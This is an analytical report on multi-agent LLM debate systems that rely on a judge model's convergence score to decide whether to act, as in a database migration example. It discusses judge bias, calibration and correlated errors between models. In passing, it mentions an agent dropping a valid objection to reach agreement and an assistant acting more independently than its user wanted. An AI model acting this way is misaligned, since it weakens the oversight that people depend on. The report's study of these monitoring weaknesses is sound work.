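# LLM-Judged Convergence Scores as the Only Risk Signal in Multi-Agent Systems

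## What a convergence score is and what it is asked to do

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Each model is called an agent and has a task, often with a role such as "security reviewer". Some systems add a judge, another model that reads what the agents have written and returns a convergence score, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely their current positions agree. A system may use the score only to end the discussion, or it may also treat a high score as permission to act. If the system uses nothing else to decide whether to stop, act or call a human, the score is its only risk signal.

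The technique began in 2023 as a way to get better answers. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, traces the basic method to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), where two rounds of debate raised accuracy on trivia questions and school arithmetic. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) used a judge to manage the debate and produce the final solution. Much of the literature still uses "judge" for a model that picks or writes the answer, but in this report it means a model that only rates agreement.

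### The loop

Each agent in a debate first answers the question alone, giving its private judgment. It then receives the question again with answers from the previous round, and revises its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write this step as y(i,t) = D(x; R(i,t)). Agent i's answer in round t depends on the question x and on R(i,t), the set of round t − 1 answers that the agent can see. In some designs, every agent sees every answer or only a few neighbours' answers. In others, a central agent collects the answers and writes the update.

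After each round, the judge reads the agents' latest positions and returns a score. Morandi's experiments used three agents from three companies (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the judge gave a one-sentence rationale with each score. A rule then turns the score into a decision. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as the Morandi baseline that halts at the first score of 0.85 or more. Below the threshold, the agents go another round, up to a cap that Morandi sets at six or eight rounds. A debate that never converges can go to a human or a stronger model, which is called escalation. More elaborate stopping rules combine scores from several rounds, but their input is still the judge's score.

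Suppose a company wants to run a migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database. This one deletes a column from the customer orders table, and the developers believe nothing uses that column any more. Three agents must decide whether the migration is safe. In the first round, the agent reviewing the script calls it correct and safe. The agent reviewing the application warns that a nightly billing job may still read the column. The agent reviewing operations says the migration is safe as long as last night's backup can be restored. In the second round, the application agent accepts the other agents' analysis and withdraws its objection, while the operations agent repeats its condition and votes to proceed. The judge returns a convergence score of 0.9, above the threshold of 0.85, so the system runs the migration even though nobody has checked the billing job's code or tried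 to restore the backup.

### Three questions, one number

The system in the example uses a single score, 0.9, to judge whether the agents agree, whether they are right, and how much harm would follow if they are wrong.

The judge could assess agreement because it had seen the positions. But "safe" and "safe if the backup works" are different positions, and a judge could reasonably score their agreement below 0.9.

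Whether the agents are right depends on the billing job in the company's code, not on their conversation. *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of debates between pairs of agents, sorts the outcomes into correct convergence, incorrect convergence and no convergence. A perfect measure of agreement would identify the debates that failed to converge, but it could not distinguish correct from incorrect convergence, because the agents agree in both.

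It is easy to start treating a measure of agreement as a measure of correctness without noticing. Morandi defines the score as a measure of how strongly positions converge and describes the judge as a measurement device, "never as a truth-arbiter". For a system that monitors agreement alone, Morandi recommends fitting the stopping rule on debates already labelled by whether they reached consensus. In the benchmark experiments, however, answer keys were available, and Morandi fitted the rule on debates labelled by whether they ended in correct answers. Morandi acknowledges the change, and it makes sense if the aim is benchmark accuracy. But the score was now used to indicate "useful or correct convergence", although its definition still mentioned only agreement.

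The harm from a wrong decision depends on facts that may not appear in the debate. Let p be the probability that the agents are wrong, L the hours lost if they are, and c the hours spent having an engineer check first. If the engineer would always catch the fault, skipping the check saves time on average only when pL < c, or p < c/L. Suppose the check takes one hour. On a test copy of the database, a failed migration might take two hours to fix, so skipping the check is better at any p below 0.5. On the live database, the same failure might take 200 hours to fix, and the limit falls to 0.005. The agents could write the same words in both cases, and the judge could give both a score of 0.9. Even if 0.9 meant a one-in-ten chance of error, which nothing so far justifies, the system should run the migration unchecked on the copy but call the engineer before running it on the live database.

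Some recent designs keep these quantities separate. *When Agreement Becomes Unsafe*, which deals with decisions that resemble medical diagnosis, argues that "agreement is not a safety certificate" because agents may converge before they have excluded the alternative that would be most harmful to miss. Its controller therefore takes the relative severity of different mistakes as a separate input, along with each agent's record of confusing one category with another. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate correctness directly in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*. Their system looks up past debates that resemble the current one, computes a cautious lower bound on how often the answer was correct in that situation, and acts only if the bound exceeds a threshold set by the user. Both methods need data from cases where the correct answer is known.

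### What "self-reported" means

A convergence score is self-reported in the sense that it comes from inside the system it is used to assess. The judge sees only what the agents write, so persuasive writing can affect the score. Rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database would give a result that doesn't depend on how persuasively the agents write.

Systems differ in how independent the judge is from the agents. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes its judge about as independent as a model reading a transcript can be. It takes the judge from a different model family, gives the judge's output only a soft weight, and checks whether the scores stay stable when the material is reordered or the judge is replaced. In Morandi's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the three debaters, so it rated its own position along with the others. Morandi lists this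 as a threat to validity. The arithmetic results suggest that the overlap alone does not break the method, but Morandi had not yet measured its effect by running a comparison with separate judges. Mixing model families does not remove the concern either, because *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* reported that a language model might not be a fair judge when the agents are different models.

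Other systems have no judge and instead ask the agents whether they agree. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework for running debates, prompts each agent to write AGREE if it accepts the current solution and DISAGREE if it does not. Depending on the setting, the debate ends when more than 50%, more than 66%, or all of the agents agree. One version of the prompt asks the agent to write AGREE if it agrees, and another only if it believes the solution is flawless, so the same tally can reflect quite different degrees of conviction. AI Counsel, a tool that lets commercial models deliberate over questions about a software project, has a similar rule, under which participants vote to stop and the default threshold is 0.66. In the migration example, such a system would have relied on the application agent's own report that its objection was settled.

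### Counting votes, and why anyone uses a judge

When agents choose from a fixed list of options, a few lines of code can measure their agreement without a model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a question as full consensus when every agent's extracted option is the same, and reports the share of initially disputed questions that end that way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) scores agreement across repeated runs of a single agent as the fraction of runs that gave the most common answer. Both measures are easy to interpret, and anyone can recompute them from the same answers and get the same result.

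A convergence score of 0.9 is a rating that a model produced after reading some text, not a count of matching answers, so it does not mean that 90% of the agents agree. With three agents, 90% agreement is impossible, because the most common answer can only have a share of 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Counting votes can also lose information. If the system reduced the migration debate to "safe" or "unsafe", the final tally would be three to nothing and the condition about the backup would disappear. A judge can take that condition into account. With long answers, there may be nothing to count. When Choi and colleagues extended their comparison from multiple-choice questions to summaries of news articles, they could not straightforwardly apply majority voting, because no two summaries are the same string. They suggest that consensus in such tasks is better defined by meaning, for example with a threshold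 on the similarity of embeddings, which are numerical representations that place texts with related content near one another. AI Counsel does something similar when it groups differently worded vote options that pass a similarity threshold of 0.85. A judge is more flexible, because its written instructions can specify which distinctions matter.

A convergence score also takes little extra compute. In Morandi's set-up, the judge adds one model call per round to the three that the agents already make, and it can be added to an existing debate system without changing the agents' prompts. Fitting a threshold to correctness requires an answer key, but running the judge does not, which matters most where no answer key will ever exist. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, study simulated debates on subjects such as policy and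 city planning. They find that researchers in these areas rely on consensus and judge scores because both are "easy to compute and intuitive to interpret", but they object to the usual inference that agreement or a good score means the answer is sound. Still, an engineer who has to triage a thousand free-text debates a day has few other signals that take so little compute.

### Reliability, validity, calibration and AUROC

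Whether the score deserves any trust breaks down into several properties, and a score can have one without the others.

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements of the same thing give the same score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the vocabulary of social-science measurement to language-model judges. It links reliability to random error, so a procedure is unreliable if running it again gives a different result. Reliability can be expressed as a share of variance. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in a judge's ratings reflects real differences between the items and 30% is measurement error. Psychologists usually consider values above 0.7 acceptable.

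Validity is how far the evidence supports using a score for a stated purpose. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly stable but measures nothing. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, making small edits to each claim. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Those figures concern overclaiming, and a judge of agreement might do better or worse. Because validity depends on the use, the 0.9 in the migration debate could be a valid measure of agreement but not of risk.

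Calibration is the match between a score and the observed frequency of whatever it is meant to predict. Suppose a company collected 100 past debates that scored about 0.9. If the agents were right in 90 of them, the score would be calibrated for correctness at that level. If they were right in only 60, it would not be, even if the judge had read the transcripts well. Calibration also means using labelled cases to fit the score to the observed frequency. Morandi used 40 labelled questions for each benchmark and recommends using 50 to 100 debates from the system's own domain.

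AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen debate that ended in a right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen debate that ended in a wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. A judge that gave 0.95 to every debate with a right answer and 0.94 to every debate with a wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, yet a threshold of 0.85 would accept every wrong answer. If the agents are right 90% of the time, a judge that returned 0.9 for every debate would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an AUROC of 0.5.

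Published results for another kind of self-report, the confidence that models state in words, give a sense of scale. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of how groups of medical language models reach consensus, compares this confidence with other signals. In one set of tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.585 on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and 0.651 on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. The MedQA figure means that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one about 59 times in 100, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

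## How the judge turns a discussion into a number

A convergence score comes from a single call to a language model, the judge. The system assembles a prompt, the judge replies, and a few lines of code extract a number from the reply. Choices made at each step can change the score even when the agents' positions stay the same.

### The scoring call

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) divides a scoring prompt into a task description, the text to be scored, a rubric and sometimes a reference answer with its score. A judge that scores agreement normally has no reference answer, so its score depends mostly on the text and the rubric.

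The judge can read either the agents' final positions or the full transcript. Morandi's judge reads only the latest positions, which keeps the prompt short and prevents settled objections from lowering the score. But if the system shortens each position to a vote and a one-line summary, the judge may not see the condition about the backup. The full transcript would show that the application agent dropped its objection without anyone checking the billing job's code. But it is several times longer, and judges tend to give longer texts higher scores.

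The prompt also fixes the form of the reply. Li and colleagues use a template that asks for written feedback followed by a whole number from 1 to 5, as does *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026). To get a score between 0 and 1, the code can subtract 1 and divide by 4, which turns a 4 into 0.75 and a 5 into 1. With a threshold of 0.85, only a 5 would then pass. Other systems let the judge write a decimal, and rounding can change whether the score passes. If the code rounds to the nearest 0.05, a reply of 0.83 becomes 0.85 and the migration runs.

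Most replies are easy to parse. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) sent 129,770 scoring requests to five judges, and only 27 replies remained unreadable after at most one retry. Their preliminary tests had exposed larger problems. In one test, the prompt specified a format that contradicted the one set in the request. None of 20 replies followed the required format under one of Google's batch settings, while all 20 did under another. In a pilot, 9 of 90 replies from Claude Opus 5.5 were cut off because the model's reasoning had used up the length allowance.

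A system therefore needs a rule for missing scores. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) replaced the few unreadable verdicts in a large benchmark with effectively random ones, which does little harm among thousands of others. A system about to alter a live database should treat a missing score as a failure to pass the threshold and should not reuse the previous round's score.

A readable reply can still contain the wrong number. One of Han and Kim's medical criteria fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the response failed, but then marked the criterion as met. A convergence judge could likewise write that the operations agent's condition is still open and return 0.9, and the code that applies the threshold would read only the 0.9.

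### A rubric for the migration

Without a rubric, the judge has to decide whether "agreement" means the same vote, the same conditions or the same reasons. The short rubric below has five anchors for the migration debate. If two descriptions fit, the judge gives the lower score.

| Score | What the agents' current positions look like |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | All agents recommend the same action under the same conditions, and their reasons can all be true. |
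| 0.75 | All agents recommend the same action, but at least one attaches a condition that the others have not accepted. |
| 0.50 | All agents recommend the same action, but their reasons contradict one another. |
| 0.25 | Most agents recommend one action, and at least one recommends another. |
| 0.00 | No action has majority support. |

In the debate from the original example, all three agents vote to proceed, but the operations agent adds the condition that last night's backup must be restorable. The other two have not taken up that condition, so the judge scores the discussion 0.75.

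In a second debate, all three agents vote to proceed without conditions. The script agent says no program reads the column. The application agent says the billing job reads it every night but fills in a default value if the column is missing. The operations agent says the company retired the billing job in the spring. The score is 0.50 despite the unanimous vote, because the application agent's account contradicts the other two.

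With a threshold of 0.85, both debates would go to another round. If the rubric had defined full agreement as "all agents recommend the same action", both would have scored 1.00 and the migration would have run. The contradiction in the second debate is also useful, because an engineer could settle it by checking whether the billing job ran last night.

The rubric still contains some arbitrary decisions. It treats contradictory reasons as worse than an unaccepted condition, and another engineer might reverse the order. It also doesn't define a score of 0.9. If the judge may use values between the anchors, the rubric gives it no basis for distinguishing 0.85 from 0.95, and the threshold lies between those two scores.

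### What moves the score when the positions stay the same

Most published measurements of judge error are about scoring the quality of answers, not agreement between agents. The scoring call is much the same in both cases, so these measurements are a reasonable guide to which errors to expect, but a less reliable guide to how large those errors will be.

Some of the error comes from randomness in the judge's output. Han and Kim had each judge score part of their material three times and counted how often two runs gave different scores. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings from 1 to 5, the scores differed in about 2% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 25% for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model almost always choose its most likely next word.

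The layout of the prompt also affects the scores. Li and colleagues held the rated answers fixed, changed the prompt around them, and compared the scores of five judges on four datasets. When they listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 32% to 46%. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o's average shift under the reversed order was modest, at most 0.29 points, or about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But any single score that changes moves by at least one point, which is 0.25 after conversion.

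Reversing the order slightly raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on the two datasets that have them. So no order is obviously correct, and a team that fits a threshold with one layout should refit it after changing the layout.

Xu and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity in six newer open-weight judges. They rotated the score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each of the five positions. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the description in last place 31% of the time and the one in first place 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (28%) than the last (17%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When a judge scored several criteria at once, moving a criterion up or down the list shifted its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A system that scores agreement,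 strength of evidence and risk in one reply could have this problem.

A judge may also respond more to the rubric than to the text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the rubric text alone, and these classifiers partly predicted the judges' scores. When the researchers reversed either the response or the criterion, the judges often failed to change their decisions accordingly.

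Length has a large effect on judges' scores, at least when they rate quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had the same models score all the answers from 0 to 5. For the same question and judge, an answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on average, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the longer answers may have deserved the higher score. A debate transcript roughly doubles in length between the first and second rounds, so if judges respond to length in the same way when they score agreement, the score would rise even if no agent had changed its position.

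Ansari and colleagues did not test tone, which could matter more when judging agreement than when judging quality, because an agent can praise the others' analysis at length and then repeat its objection. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) offers some indirect evidence that judges mix up neighbouring qualities. Its judges read logs of an assistant's work and rated how much the user would trust the assistant. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work (r = 0.70) but responded only weakly to whether the assistant had acted more independently than the user wanted. But in a separate study with 30 people, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so. A judge scoring agreement could similarly give a discussion a high score because the discussion looks competent.

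Judges also tend to give some scores far more often than others. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers under the standard prompt, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small tended to give a 4. This clustering makes a threshold less precise than it looks. If a convergence judge almost always gives 0.8 or 0.9, moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 changes almost nothing, but moving it from 0.89 to 0.91 blocks nearly everything that used to pass.

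### Judges that rank alike but score differently

Two judges can rank debates in nearly the same order and still disagree about which ones pass. Correlation and AUROC do not measure this disagreement, because adding the same amount to every score does not change either one.

Proactivity-Gym, a test environment by Oh and colleagues, simulates several days in which an assistant helps a user. Two judges scored the same 2,070 runs with the same prompts. One score, from 0 to 1, measured whether the assistant's work was correct and grounded in information it had seen.

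| Measure | Qwen 3.8-27B, mean | Gemini 3.8-Flash, mean | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded work (0 to 1) | 0.427 | 0.597 | 0.918 |
| Complete and usable work (0 to 1) | 0.179 | 0.345 | 0.892 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.335 | 3.201 | 0.894 |

On correct and grounded work, Gemini gave scores that were 0.170 higher on average. The average gap ignoring direction was also 0.170, so Gemini must have given the higher score in practically every run where the judges differed. But on trust, Gemini's scores were slightly lower on average, so a team could not measure its leniency once and apply the same correction everywhere.

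This did little harm to comparisons between assistants. When Oh and colleagues averaged the scores for each combination of model and software, the two judges ranked the combinations almost identically on overall task performance. A fixed threshold is much more sensitive to the choice of judge. If a team fits a threshold of 0.85 with one judge and then switches to a judge that scores 0.17 higher, a debate that used to get 0.70 now gets 0.87, and the system acts on it. The team could score a few hundred old debates with both judges and move the threshold so that the same share passes. That would restore the old behaviour, but it would not show that either judge's scores were at the right level. The same check is useful when a provider updates a model without changing its name, which can also change the scores.

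### When the judge shares a model with an agent

In Morandi's experiments, the judge was also a debater. Ansari and colleagues measured how this kind of overlap affects ratings of quality. They compared the rank each of eight models gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the others did. All eight models favoured themselves, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

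The judges showed the bias without being told which model had written each answer, so hiding the names would not remove it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric left it about the same, at 1.26 places.

The scores were less consistent than the ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges gave them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet still ranked them above 94% of the competing answers, because a strict judge can score its own answers low and the others even lower. Since a threshold uses the score and not the rank, using the same model as judge and agent could make a system more or less likely to act, depending on the model.

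A judge may be similarly biased toward an agent from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran 9,312 comparisons among four families of open-weight models, with no judge rating its own text. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma). Familiarity may partly explain this. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per word fragment to text from their own family as to text from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%.

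Other studies found a less consistent effect. *Play Favorites* found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges, and one small Llama model scored its own text lower than expected. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families, two of which also served as judges, and detected no family preference.

None of these experiments asked a judge to rate agreement, and the bias could work differently in that task. If the judge shares a model with the script agent, it might treat that agent's wording as the consensus and overlook the operations agent's condition. It might also give extra weight to an objection from an agent that shares its model and lower the score. Using a judge model from outside the debate is a simple precaution against both, although it doesn't make the judge's errors independent of the agents'.

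### Clearer rubrics and the Han and Kim study

Much of the error above seems to come from vague instructions, so better anchors might reduce it. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested a way to write them without human labels. They used disagreement among judges to find the unclear parts of a rubric, then had a model rewrite them.

The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The material came from SummEval, HealthBench and USR Topical-Chat. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations in which physicians had marked whether each response met a criterion, and USR Topical-Chat is a set of dialogues with human ratings. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into separate clauses, while HealthBench's 34 criteria served as clauses unchanged. The judges applied every clause to a development sample,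 and Han and Kim counted how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote the 23 most disputed clauses and added examples of a clear pass and a clear fail where the sample contained them.

The study has a good control. Almost any edit that adds examples might make judges agree more, so Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite 23 clauses drawn at random from those the procedure had not selected. The other conditions were the original rubric, the same rubric split into a list, a single rewrite of the whole rubric, and a published scoring prompt for comparison. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation.

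They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the judges always agree, and 0 means they disagree as much as they would if their scores were shuffled at random. On graded scales, Han and Kim's version counts a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

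On SummEval, alpha rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), from 0.577 to 0.646, meaning that disagreement fell from about 42% of the chance level to about 35%. Alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the randomly chosen edits, so choosing the disputed clauses made a difference.

Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares how often two sets of scores rank a pair of summaries in the same order with how often they rank it in the opposite order. Tau changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

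Neither of the other two datasets showed an effect by Han and Kim's standard. On HealthBench, alpha fell by 0.012. Agreement with the physicians, measured by accuracy, fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The procedure had edited only 5 of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the items. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027. The interval excluded zero, but the rise was smaller than the required 0.05, and agreement with humans barely changed.

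Han and Kim explain that disagreement among judges can reveal that a clause has several readings, but not which reading the human raters had in mind. The editor picks one, and the judges follow it. In the migration example, some judges might take "agreement" to mean the same vote, and others the same vote under the same conditions. If an editor then specified that only the vote counts, the judges would consistently give both debates 1.00, and the condition about the backup would no longer affect the score.

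Han and Kim did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so their study cannot rule out a small improvement in agreement with humans. The human ratings are also noisy, and the editor came from the same family as three of the judges. But on all three datasets, agreement was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing random ones, although every interval for the difference included zero.

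Other work is more favourable to anchors. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that representative examples and added context brought judges closer to human raters, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further apart. Their humans and models used the same edited rubric, whereas Han and Kim compared new rubrics with existing human ratings. That may explain much of the difference in results, since an edit can bring people and models together if both read it. Xu and colleagues found that worked examples at the two ends of the scale cut the spread of position bias to 0.66 of its original level, while telling the judge to ignore the order left it at 0.99.

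Anchors can make a score more repeatable and its meaning more explicit, but an engineer still has to define them, preferably after scoring some real debates by hand.

### What averaging removes

Another common remedy is to average several scores. This only reduces errors that differ from one score to the next.

Xu and colleagues found that averaging ten scores, each made with the rubric's descriptions in a different order, improved the judge's correlation with human ratings. Averaging ten scores made with the same order gave only 8% of that improvement, because the judge repeated nearly the same error each time. Averaging across three different orders gave 70% of it.

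Using different judges removes errors that are peculiar to one judge, but judges also make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges have errors of similar size, with an average correlation of ρ between them. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

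Even strong LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

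When a score is compared with a threshold, averaging several judges' scores can make a shared error more harmful. Suppose the first migration debate deserves 0.75, but three judges all tend to overlook the condition about the backup, which adds 0.15 to each score. Each judge also has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.06. A single judge's scores then centre on 0.90 and fall below the threshold of 0.85 about one time in five. When that happens, the debate goes to another round. The average of the three scores also centres on 0.90, but its standard deviation is only 0.035, so it falls below 0.85 about one time in thirteen. Averaging therefore makes the score more repeatable, but it also makes the system run the migration more often.

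## Why agreement is weak evidence when agents share errors

Like LLM judges, debating agents can make the same mistakes as one another because their training text overlaps and agents in one system often read the same documents. Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, even when each agent answers before reading the others' replies.

### Three agents and a yes-or-no question

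Suppose three agents each answer the question "Is this migration safe?", and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. They agree with probability 0.520, so 98.5% of their unanimous answers are right (0.512 ÷ 0.520).

Now suppose the agents sometimes rely on the same source. All three read the same old documentation, which lists no program that uses the column, and all three give whatever answer it implies. Their votes then amount to a single draw, which is right 80% of the time. If this happens half the time:

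P(all right) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656

P(all wrong) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

Only 0.656 ÷ 0.760 = 86.3% of the unanimous answers are now right.

| How often the agents share one draw | All right | All wrong | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.512 | 0.008 | 98.5% |
| 10% of the time | 0.541 | 0.027 | 95.2% |
| 50% of the time | 0.656 | 0.104 | 86.3% |
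| Always | 0.800 | 0.200 | 80.0% |

Each agent is right 80% of the time in every row, so testing them individually would not show which row applies. In this simple model, the share of common draws equals the correlation between any two agents' errors. The three agents' unanimous answers would be right 88.3% of the time if the agents' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges.

Adding agents can make unanimity less informative. Ten independent agents who all agreed would be wrong about once in a million times. But if they shared one draw half the time, their unanimous answers would be right only 81.9% of the time, less often than for three agents. Ten separate draws rarely all match, so when ten agents agree, they most likely shared one.

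A shared habit can weaken agreement as evidence, just as a shared source can. If 80% of a company's migrations are safe, an agent that always answers "safe" is right 80% of the time. Three such agents always agree, so their agreement gives the company no new information about whether a particular migration is safe.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic reason to hope that several agents will do better than one is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury is right with the same probability p, above one half, and the members err independently. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the jury grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties). With p = 0.8, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of eleven 98.8%. If p is below one half, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

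If the jurors share one draw half the time, the majority is right at most 90% of the time, however large the jury, because the shared draws are right only 80% of the time.

Condorcet's assumptions can also fail when no agent copies another or relies on the same source. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions. Three-quarters of the questions are easy, and each agent gets them right 95% of the time. The rest are hard, and each agent gets them right only 35% of the time. Average accuracy is 80%, and the agents err independently on any given question. But only 90.5% of their unanimous answers are right, because they tend to fail on the same questions. On the hard questions, the share is just 13.5%.

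### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

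Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised this rate by about 5 points. A team that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models with unusually similar errors.

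This rate is calculated only on questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often both are wrong. On yes-or-no questions it would always be 100%, since there is only one wrong answer.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, ran a smaller test with newer models, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). The models' preferences for particular letters would predict 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%, against a predicted 31%). With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 of 12 (50%, against a predicted 27%), a difference that could be chance. All four models missed six of the questions. Ding warns that some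 GPQA questions look ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so a few of these shared errors may not be errors.

Question difficulty could explain much of the pattern. The working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared models on 27,842 questions and found a median agreement of 0.498 after correcting for chance. After Zinner also adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is near zero. A later panel of ten models still showed a small positive dependence between model families. Zinner concludes that high agreement alone does not reveal a hidden "monoculture" of models that all think alike.

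That matters to someone studying why models fail, but it does little to reassure someone relying on their agreement. In the example with easy and hard questions, difficulty was the only thing the agents had in common, and it still raised the error rate of unanimous answers from 1.5% to 9.5%. To correct for difficulty, an engineer would need to know how hard the current question is for these models, which usually requires similar labelled cases.

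Agents may be less likely to make the same error if they can decline to answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), strong models that had to choose gave the same wrong answer in more than 75% of their joint errors, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models could abstain, the rate fell below the 33% expected by chance. The study covered only hiring decisions, but adding a "cannot tell" option for agents that review migrations takes little effort.

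### Wrong agreement within a single model

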